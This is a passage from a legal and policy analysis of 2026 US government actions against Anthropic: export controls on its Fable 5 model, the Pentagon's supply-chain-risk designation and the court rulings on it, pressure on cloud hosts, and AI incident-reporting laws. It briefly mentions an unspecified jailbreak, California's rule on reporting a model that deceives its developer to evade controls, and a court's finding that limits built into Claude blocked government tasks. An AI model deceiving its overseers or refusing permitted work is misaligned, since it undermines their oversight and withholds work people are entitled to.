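In its 2009 opinion, the bureau described the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items". That person acts with the authority of the party that gets the main benefit from the deal. Amazon appears to control the sending because it copies the model into its regional accounts, but Anthropic seems to get the main benefit because it keeps most of the revenue. Which of them chooses the regions probably depends on their distribution agreement, which is unpublished.

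According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a cloud provider is generally not the exporter of data that its users place in the cloud. Amazon could not rely on this rule because it not only stores Anthropic's model but also runs it and sells access to it.

Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic's chief executive and wrote that "you" must apply for a licence. Section 744.22 likewise lets the bureau inform "you" individually of a licence requirement. Read literally, the letter put the new requirement on Anthropic, not on Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

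Amazon could hardly have ignored the letter, though, because the EAR forbid anyone to service an item in connection with a violation that has happened or is about to happen. If serving foreigners violated the order, Amazon would have taken a serious risk by knowingly running the model for Anthropic. That prohibition would not have applied if serving them was not an export, because there would have been no violation.

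Amazon had presumably sent the Stockholm copy to Sweden before the order. Lutnick's letter also covered transfers within a foreign country, which the EAR define as a change in who uses an item or what it is used for. But under the 2014 opinion, a Swedish customer's queries would probably not be a transfer, so the copy could arguably have kept running.

None of this was tested, because Anthropic asked Amazon to cut off everyone's access and Amazon did. To be sure of binding a distributor, a department would have to write to it as well or publish a general rule.

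### The lawsuit, the House letter and the bill

On 23 June, an Anthropic customer sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) identifies the customer as Legion, a litigation-technology company. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its platform, and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that using a model in the cloud is not a release and that the models are protected informational materials.

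Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). A week later the department lifted the controls, which left little for a judge to cancel. Courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, although Legion could argue that Lutnick might issue another letter. The current status of the case is unclear.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions, set out in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the notice process for emerging technology, what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

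The members asked for a reply by 26 June. It is unclear whether Lutnick ever answered them.

Congress was already working on this gap before Fable 5 existed. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby. The bill would let the department control a foreign person's use of an American item over the internet if the department decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would clearly cover the handler in Toronto, and probably a foreign colleague in Ohio too, since the user and the item need only be in different places.

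A bill introduced in the Senate in December 2025, also called the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress, is much narrower:

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the public control list |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to certain countries, including China |
| Kind of access | Any network connection | Rented cloud infrastructure, from outside the United States |
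| Time limit | None | Ten years |

The Senate bill would probably not have supported the June order. It targets Chinese companies that rent American computers to train models, whereas Anthropic's customers use a finished model.

Supporters of both bills thought the existing law needed changing. The Senate sponsors said it "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). This helps Anthropic's side only a little, because Congress sometimes passes a law to clarify a power that already exists, and courts give little weight to bills that have not passed.

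The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee in January, and Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no further action in June. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers restricted models that a company deploys overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

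The draft puts the boundary close to where the American bureau's cloud opinions had put it before June 2026. A Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model in a data centre in Stockholm, but not to run the model on a server in China to answer a Swedish customer's questions.

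## How governments press a developer through its cloud partners

On 27 February 2026, more than three months before the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. If they had obeyed him in full, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power and about half its sales.

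Since December 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have competed for orders under a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. They also sell to intelligence and civilian agencies. An official without the power to shut down a model can instead threaten its cloud host's government business.

### The dispute over military uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

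In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

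Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or anyone affiliated with it. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this account, which neither side disputed.

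Amodei refused in public on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. At 5:14 pm, Hegseth posted that contractors were barred from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

Agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI service. The State Department told staff in a message to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration.

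The president's order had no apparent basis in statute, according to Lawfare. The supply chain law could support a government-wide ban, but only if the defence secretary, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence each issued an order after giving Anthropic notice.

### A broad ban and a narrow one

On 4 March Anthropic received two formal letters from the Pentagon. Each relied on a different law:

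- **Section 3252** of Title 10 lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems.
- **Section 4713** of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, lets an agency exclude a technology supplier from its contracts and subcontracts if "any person" might manipulate the product to disrupt its use.

Both laws concern what the government buys, directly or through its contractors. Neither lets Hegseth bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But he did not withdraw his post, so contractors had to decide whether to follow its broader ban.

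| A cloud provider's dealings | Broad reading: no business with Anthropic | Narrow reading: no Claude in Pentagon contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Renting computers to Anthropic | Must stop | Can continue |
| Selling Claude to an insurer | Must stop | Can continue |
| Selling Claude to the Pentagon | Must stop | Must stop |
| Investing in Anthropic | No new purchases; unclear for shares already held | Can continue |
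| Using Claude to write its own software | Must stop | Can continue outside Pentagon work |

Under the broad reading, the insurer in Ohio would have lost Claude on Bedrock even if it had never sold anything to the military. Switching to Anthropic's own API would hardly have helped, since that depends on the same cloud companies' machines. The narrow reading would not have affected the insurer unless it also handled claims for a Pentagon health programme, in which case it would have had to remove Claude only from that work.

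Anthropic told the court that the measures, if fully applied, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That estimate does not seem to include the loss of its cloud hosts, which would have cost far more.

Amodei told customers from the start that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts (Fortune, 2026). The Justice Department later took a similar position in court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that contractors could use Claude for other work, and that the section 3252 designation would not even stop a contractor from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a Pentagon security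 system.

The section 4713 designation, which a court has since upheld, may be stricter on that last point. Federal contract rules apply it to anything a contractor uses in performing the contract, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). An Amazon engineer who uses Claude to help write code for the Pentagon might therefore breach this designation while complying with the other.

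### What the cloud providers told customers and courts

On 5 March, the day after the letters arrived, Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that Claude could stay in its office software, GitHub and Foundry for every customer except the Pentagon, and that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on other projects, KQ2 reported. Google and Amazon made similar statements on 6 March, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Google kept selling Claude through Vertex AI. Amazon kept it on Bedrock and on GovCloud, its service for government customers with sensitive work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

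All three companies accepted the narrow ban at once, before any court had ruled on it. AWS said it was helping Pentagon customers move to "alternatives running on AWS". This cost Amazon little, because it also earns money when customers use other models on its servers. To obey the broad ban, Amazon would have had to give up Anthropic as a customer and an investment.

Microsoft also went to court, asking the judge in a brief dated 10 March to pause the designation for existing contracts while Anthropic's case went ahead (Microsoft, 2026). It complained that Hegseth had given the Pentagon six months to replace Claude but contractors no time. Microsoft had built Claude into products it sold to the military, so it would have to find every use, rebuild the products and check that they still met its contracts. It also did not know whether it could use Claude for purposes incidental to Pentagon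 work.

Microsoft wrote that continuing to work with Anthropic would "pose new risks" even in business that the designation still allowed, partly because the government might later ban all commercial dealings, as Hegseth had said it would. A partner can reasonably sign fewer or shorter contracts with a developer because of such a threat, even if its lawyers think the threat has no legal force.

Microsoft's brief was cautious toward the Pentagon. Microsoft wrote that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war on its own, which is close to Anthropic's position, but added that it believed the government shared this view. It asked for time to negotiate and did not argue that Anthropic should win. GeekWire still saw the filing as a sign that Microsoft was willing to take on the federal government and that its ties to Anthropic were deepening.

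Amazon and Google were less visible. The list of outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) includes no cloud company, though it includes Google and OpenAI employees writing in a personal capacity and the trade associations that joined TechNet's brief. Those associations said that contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen, but did not name the companies involved. A trade association can oppose the Pentagon on behalf of members that do not want to confront a large customer under their own names.

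The cloud companies' spending is better evidence of what they expected. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon bought more shares in Anthropic, and both Amazon and Google signed long computing agreements with it. By then a judge had temporarily blocked Hegseth's ban, but the case was far from over. Amazon and Google would hardly have spent so much if they had thought the broad ban was likely to return.

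### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin heard the section 3252 case in San Francisco and blocked that designation and both social media orders on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears section 4713 cases, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June.

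The final rulings came a month apart and went in opposite directions.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Can openly insisting on contract limits create the risk? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
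| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

#### The August ruling

The government's reasons for the section 3252 designation came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence, which nobody rebutted, that it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down once a copy of Claude is running on Pentagon systems. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new model before using it.

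The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin replied that the same was true of many technology suppliers, and that only its questions and public statements set Anthropic apart. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

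Lin called Hegseth's order to contractors a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on a company's business partners to cut it off. The government conceded that the order had no statutory basis. At the July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer said Hegseth had no authority beyond what the purchasing law gave him, according to Parloff's (2026) live account. Anthropic's lawyer pointed out that Hegseth's post was still online.

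Lin thought the post could do harm even though it was unlawful. The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the boycott by "quietly declining" to give future work to companies that ignored it. A cloud provider that lost a contract this way might never be able to prove why.

#### The September ruling

The D.C. Circuit divided two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that someone can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. The majority found that the limits Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority thought these events gave the Pentagon enough reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

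Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for enforcing limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, makes the same objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

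The different wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict, since Anthropic fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and the statutes do not settle that. Lin's account of the evidence is more detailed and weakens some of the majority's examples. In one of the incidents the government relied on, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the military operation. The majority's strongest point is that a buyer that needs a tool for every lawful purpose has a real reason to avoid one whose maker forbids some of those purposes.

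#### What remains in force

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. According to Parloff, it planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September. The Pentagon has no recognised authority to make Amazon, Google or Microsoft drop Anthropic altogether, and its lawyers no longer claim that it does.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive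 in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the conflict with Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to take this one.

Lin's decision may not last either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. About a week after she ruled, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was right about the section 4713 designation, which her ruling did not cover. But a contractor reading his post could easily think the ban was wider than it was.

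### When persuasion becomes coercion

American officials may criticise a company and ask others to stop dealing with it, but they may not threaten those others to suppress the company's speech. The Supreme Court applied this rule to distributors in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, and police officers visited the distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. The commission could not ban a book, but the distributors stopped selling the listed titles. The Court held that the commission had censored the books by intimidating the distributors.

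*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) involved payment companies. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, a classified advertising website. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official letterhead, telling them to stop processing payments for the site and mentioning the federal money laundering law. Both companies cut off Backpage within days. Visa later said that it had not felt threatened. The appeals court did not accept this explanation and ordered Dart to stop pressuring the companies. His lack of direct power to regulate credit cards did not matter, because the companies could still reasonably fear an investigation.

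The Supreme Court confirmed the approach unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that such conduct, if proved, would be unlawful coercion. Judges now commonly look at four things:

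- the official's words and tone
- the official's power over the company
- whether the company took the words as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences

Hegseth's post looks coercive on nearly all of these factors. He gave an order, he controlled contracts the companies wanted, and law firms warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. He did not state a penalty, but a contractor could easily guess it. Lin cited *Vullo* only for the point that pressure on business relationships can violate free speech, and decided the case on the related ground of retaliation.

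By contrast, the Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude, and can require Amazon not to use it in Pentagon work, without coercing anyone in this sense, because a buyer may choose what it buys. Legal problems arise when a buyer uses its purchases to control what its suppliers do in their other business.

The coercion cases concern speech, so they would protect a developer best when officials are punishing it for its opinions. If an official asked Amazon to withdraw Claude because of a dangerous jailbreak, Anthropic would first have to show that the official was trying to suppress speech, and courts have not settled how far a model's answers count as speech.

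The developer must also show that the pressure caused its partner's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose social media posts had been removed sued officials who had urged the platforms to act. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the platforms had their own moderation rules and had often applied them before the officials got involved. A cloud provider also has its own rules, so a developer could face the same problem.

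A win in court may also come too late to help a developer, which would need an order within days if it lost its cloud host overnight. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted in 2018.

### Amazon and WikiLeaks

An early case involved Amazon and WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. WikiLeaks began releasing secret American diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010 and, after attacks on its website, moved the site to Amazon's cloud servers. On 30 November, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon to ask about the hosting. Amazon removed the site the next day and told his office. Lieberman praised the decision and called on other companies to do the same.

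Amazon said reports that it had removed WikiLeaks because of the inquiry were "inaccurate", and it also denied that the attacks on the site were the reason. It said WikiLeaks had broken the AWS terms of service, which required customers to own or control the rights to their content and not to use it in a way that caused injury. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks clearly did not control the rights to the classified cables, and could not have edited 250,000 of them carefully enough to protect the people named.

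The argument about injury was reasonable, but the one about rights was weaker because American law gives no copyright in the federal government's own documents. Neither explains why Amazon acted within a day of the call. Most likely, the call prompted Amazon to look at a customer it had not examined before, and Amazon then found a reason in its terms to remove the site. If so, Amazon's statement was technically defensible, but the senator's office still helped cause the removal.

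No court ruled on Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks. Lieberman could not order Amazon to do anything, and his staff had apparently only asked questions. Under *Backpage v. Dart*, his lack of direct authority would not have defeated a case against him. But *Murthy* suggests that WikiLeaks would have struggled to show that Amazon acted because of him, given Amazon's own explanation. WikiLeaks moved to European hosts and stayed online.

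### When a cloud provider is likely to resist

Amazon dropped WikiLeaks in a day but kept Anthropic through months of hostility from the Pentagon. The biggest difference was how much money Amazon stood to lose. WikiLeaks was a small customer, while in the spring of 2026 Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth tens of billions of dollars on paper and Claude was one of Bedrock's main attractions.

The Pentagon had less financial leverage over Amazon than it might seem. Anthropic has since promised AWS an average of $11 billion a year, while the shared Pentagon cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion in total, divided among four companies over several years. That comparison leaves out Amazon's other government work and everything else officials can influence, such as merger reviews and permits for data centres. Even so, Amazon would have had to give up a great deal to satisfy Hegseth in full.

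The legal basis of a demand matters almost as much. A provider with a large stake in a developer will resist a demand with weak legal backing, but it will rarely defy an order backed by criminal penalties. The cloud companies removed Claude from Pentagon work because the designation covered that work and refusing could lose them contracts. They ignored the wider ban because Hegseth had no authority to impose it. When Anthropic told Amazon in June that an export order required it to withdraw two models, Amazon withdrew them the same night.

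It also helped that Microsoft, Google and Amazon took the same position within two days. The Pentagon depends on all three for computing and could not easily have punished them together. One company resisting alone would have been more exposed, especially if its rivals were ready to take over its contracts.

A provider's interests can also favour partial compliance. Google sells Gemini, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, so each could offer another model to a Pentagon customer that could no longer use Claude. None of the three providers had much commercial reason to defend Claude's use in military work, and only Microsoft asked a court in its own name to delay the ban.

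Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a smaller developer. A start-up that brings in little revenue and rents from a single cloud provider that has not invested in it would be closer to WikiLeaks' position. Its host could end the contract under standard terms that let it act on a government request, and the start-up might never learn that an official had contacted the host.

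## When cloud companies must identify customers or report risks

Amazon's chief executive warned government officials about Fable 5 in conversations with them. American law did not require Amazon to report the jailbreak, and no procedure governed what officials did with the warning or when they had to tell Anthropic. Formal reporting channels exist, and governments are planning more, but most rely on developers to report on themselves.

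| Channel | Who reports | Trigger | Who receives it | What the developer learns | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US customer-identification rule (proposed) | Cloud provider | A foreign customer training a large model that could help hackers | Commerce Department | No duty to notify the customer | Limits on foreign accounts linked to hacking |
| California's SB 53 | Developer; others may | A serious incident, usually involving injury | State emergency office | No guaranteed notice if someone else reports | Referral to federal officials; fines for failing to report |
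| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer | Much the same | Office in the state's financial regulator | It makes the report itself | Fines for failing to report |
| US vulnerability clearinghouse | Participants, voluntarily | A flaw in software | Treasury and security agencies | No published rule | A patch |
| US reporting system for AI companies (planned) | Developers | Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Federal task force | It makes the report itself | Undecided |
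| EU complaint | A company that builds the model into its own product | A suspected breach of the AI Act | EU AI Office | The case against it, once the Commission requests information | Fines, restriction or recall |

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities, a practice known as know-your-customer (KYC). On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a similar duty for American companies that rent out computing power, and for their foreign resellers. Hackers had been renting American servers under false names, and President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to deal with this.

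Under the proposal, a provider such as AWS would have to determine whether each customer was American or foreign. It would have to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and network addresses, verify their identities, and find out who really owned the account. It would have 15 days to tell the department about any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for hacking. The department could ban or limit accounts held by a particular foreigner, or by all customers in a country, if it had linked that person or country to malicious hacking.

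The department has apparently never finished the rule. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the Substack writer okhodjaev found no final version more than two years later. Trump also weakened the basis for the part about AI training in January 2025, when he revoked the Biden order that had called for it. By contrast, Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic one day after Jassy raised Amazon's finding.

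A finished rule would have done little to help anyone obey that letter, because the checks apply to whoever opens and controls an account. Amazon would have confirmed that the insurer was an Ohio company but learned nothing about the 12 claims handlers who are not US citizens. The rule might not cover Bedrock on its own, because it applies to services on which customers can run software of their choice, and a Bedrock customer may only be sending text to someone else's model. Most Bedrock customers would probably face the checks anyway, since the same AWS account lets them rent servers.

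Export guidance already gives cloud companies a reason to ask what their foreign customers are training. The bureau advised in May 2025 that a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a customer based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who help with such training may need a licence too. Export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a provider cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs.

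The guidance creates no general duty to report customers. The government would learn about a suspicious customer if the provider applied for a licence or admitted a violation, but the provider can avoid both by turning the customer away.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they must report four kinds of incident involving their own models:

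- Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

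Anthropic would have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would have to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation from the largest developers.

Amazon's finding fits none of these descriptions. The researchers' prompts injured nobody, and Fable 5 did not deceive Anthropic. Amazon has no duty to report on Claude in any case, even if it must report on its own large models. Its staff could still have filed a report, because the office must accept reports from the public. The office may forward reports to the federal government, and the law does not require it to tell Anthropic that someone else has filed one.

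New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it uses similar definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both state laws leave a gap when a cloud provider runs the model. Suppose a thief copies Claude's weights from one of Amazon's Bedrock accounts, and someone dies in an attack that uses them. Anthropic would have to report this, but it cannot see inside those accounts. Its deadline would start only after it found out, probably from Amazon. Neither law requires Amazon to tell Anthropic, though their private contract may.

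### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the export order, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. Much of it directs agencies to protect federal systems from AI-assisted attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also sets up a voluntary framework for testing models before release and a clearinghouse for software flaws. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives cloud companies no specific role in either.

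#### Access before release

The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may ask for that decision while still building a model. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. On this schedule, government testers would see a model like Mythos Preview before early partners such as Amazon and Microsoft.

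Some cloud companies also develop AI models and have already dealt with government testers in that role. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements to let the government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a frontier model. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. The disclaimer limits only the powers created by that section, so it did not stop Lutnick from turning to export law ten days later.

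Officials had until 1 August to design the framework. They finished it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials expect a cloud provider to withhold a covered model or to report the results of its own tests.

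#### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI went through a government review before the framework existed. On 25 June it told employees that it would not launch its GPT-5.6 models broadly, because two White House offices had asked it to stagger the release while agencies evaluated them. Lutnick also called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned him against proceeding without approval from agencies other than Lutnick's, according to press reports cited by okhodjaev.

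From 26 June, only about 20 organisations could use the models, through OpenAI's own API and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI had given the government the organisations' names, and an internal memo described officials as approving access one customer at a time. CAISI completed its review, and the models became broadly available on 9 July. Cloud marketplaces therefore had no GPT-5.6 to sell for almost two weeks, and officials did not need to order them to withhold it.

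Accounts differ on how voluntary the limited launch was. In a statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI wrote that it had limited the launch at the government's request. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated". A White House spokesperson told CNBC that officials had given no approval and that companies did not need any.

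The spokesperson had a point, since the June order did not require OpenAI to wait. But Lutnick had cut off Anthropic's best models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could reasonably fear the same treatment if it refused. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the arrangement as licensing in all but name, which is closer to what happened to GPT-5.6 than the White House's description. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

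The preview did not follow the order's timetable either. The 30 days are supposed to run before trusted partners receive a model, but OpenAI's partners were using GPT-5.6 while officials were still reviewing it. Tech Policy Press points out that nobody had defined when the period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. It recommends a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model by default.

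#### The clearinghouse for software flaws

On 14 July the White House launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, with help from the NSA and other security agencies. According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), AI companies are meant to use their models to look for flaws, software companies to write patches, and operators of critical infrastructure to install them. Amazon could plausibly fill all three roles.

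The Gold Eagle clearinghouse would have been only partly useful in June. It could have told the companies responsible for fixing the software flaws in Amazon's report about them, though Anthropic said the flaws were already known. But the order gives it no role in judging a jailbreak.

According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities when it launched. Mayer Brown notes that the announcement did not name the participants or specify how long they must keep findings to themselves and whether they have to patch anything. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown but the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Anthropic promised to take part when it got Fable 5 back.

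#### A reporting system for AI companies

The federal government may soon have a dedicated channel for jailbreaks. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the most advanced AI.

Emil Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). He is the Pentagon official whose memo supported designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic may be wary of how he uses its reports. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but participants at its first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or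 rules.

Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft apparently did not sign. If Michael builds the system around the signatories, it could leave out two of the largest sellers of other companies' models.

### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

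The European Union has set out in much more detail how a complaint can lead to a ban. Since 2 August 2026, "downstream providers" have had the right to complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as Claude. A downstream provider is a company that offers an AI system with a model built into it, whether the model is its own or someone else's.

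Amazon would probably not qualify just by listing Claude on Bedrock, because it would be selling access to the model rather than a system of its own. It would qualify if it built Claude into an assistant and offered the assistant in Europe under the Amazon name. Microsoft would more clearly qualify if it sold Europeans its office software with Claude built in. Some products fall in between, such as a Bedrock tool that adds Amazon's software to whichever model the customer picks.

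A complaint can then lead to these steps:

1. **Complaint (Article 89).** The company gives a contact at the developer, describes the facts, and explains which rule it thinks the developer broke. The AI Office has no deadline for responding and does not have to open a case or tell the developer.
2. **Request for information (Article 91).** The Commission can require documents from the developer. It must state its legal basis and purpose, so the developer now learns what the investigation is about.
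3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can test the model or appoint independent experts. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can ask for access through an API or for source code.
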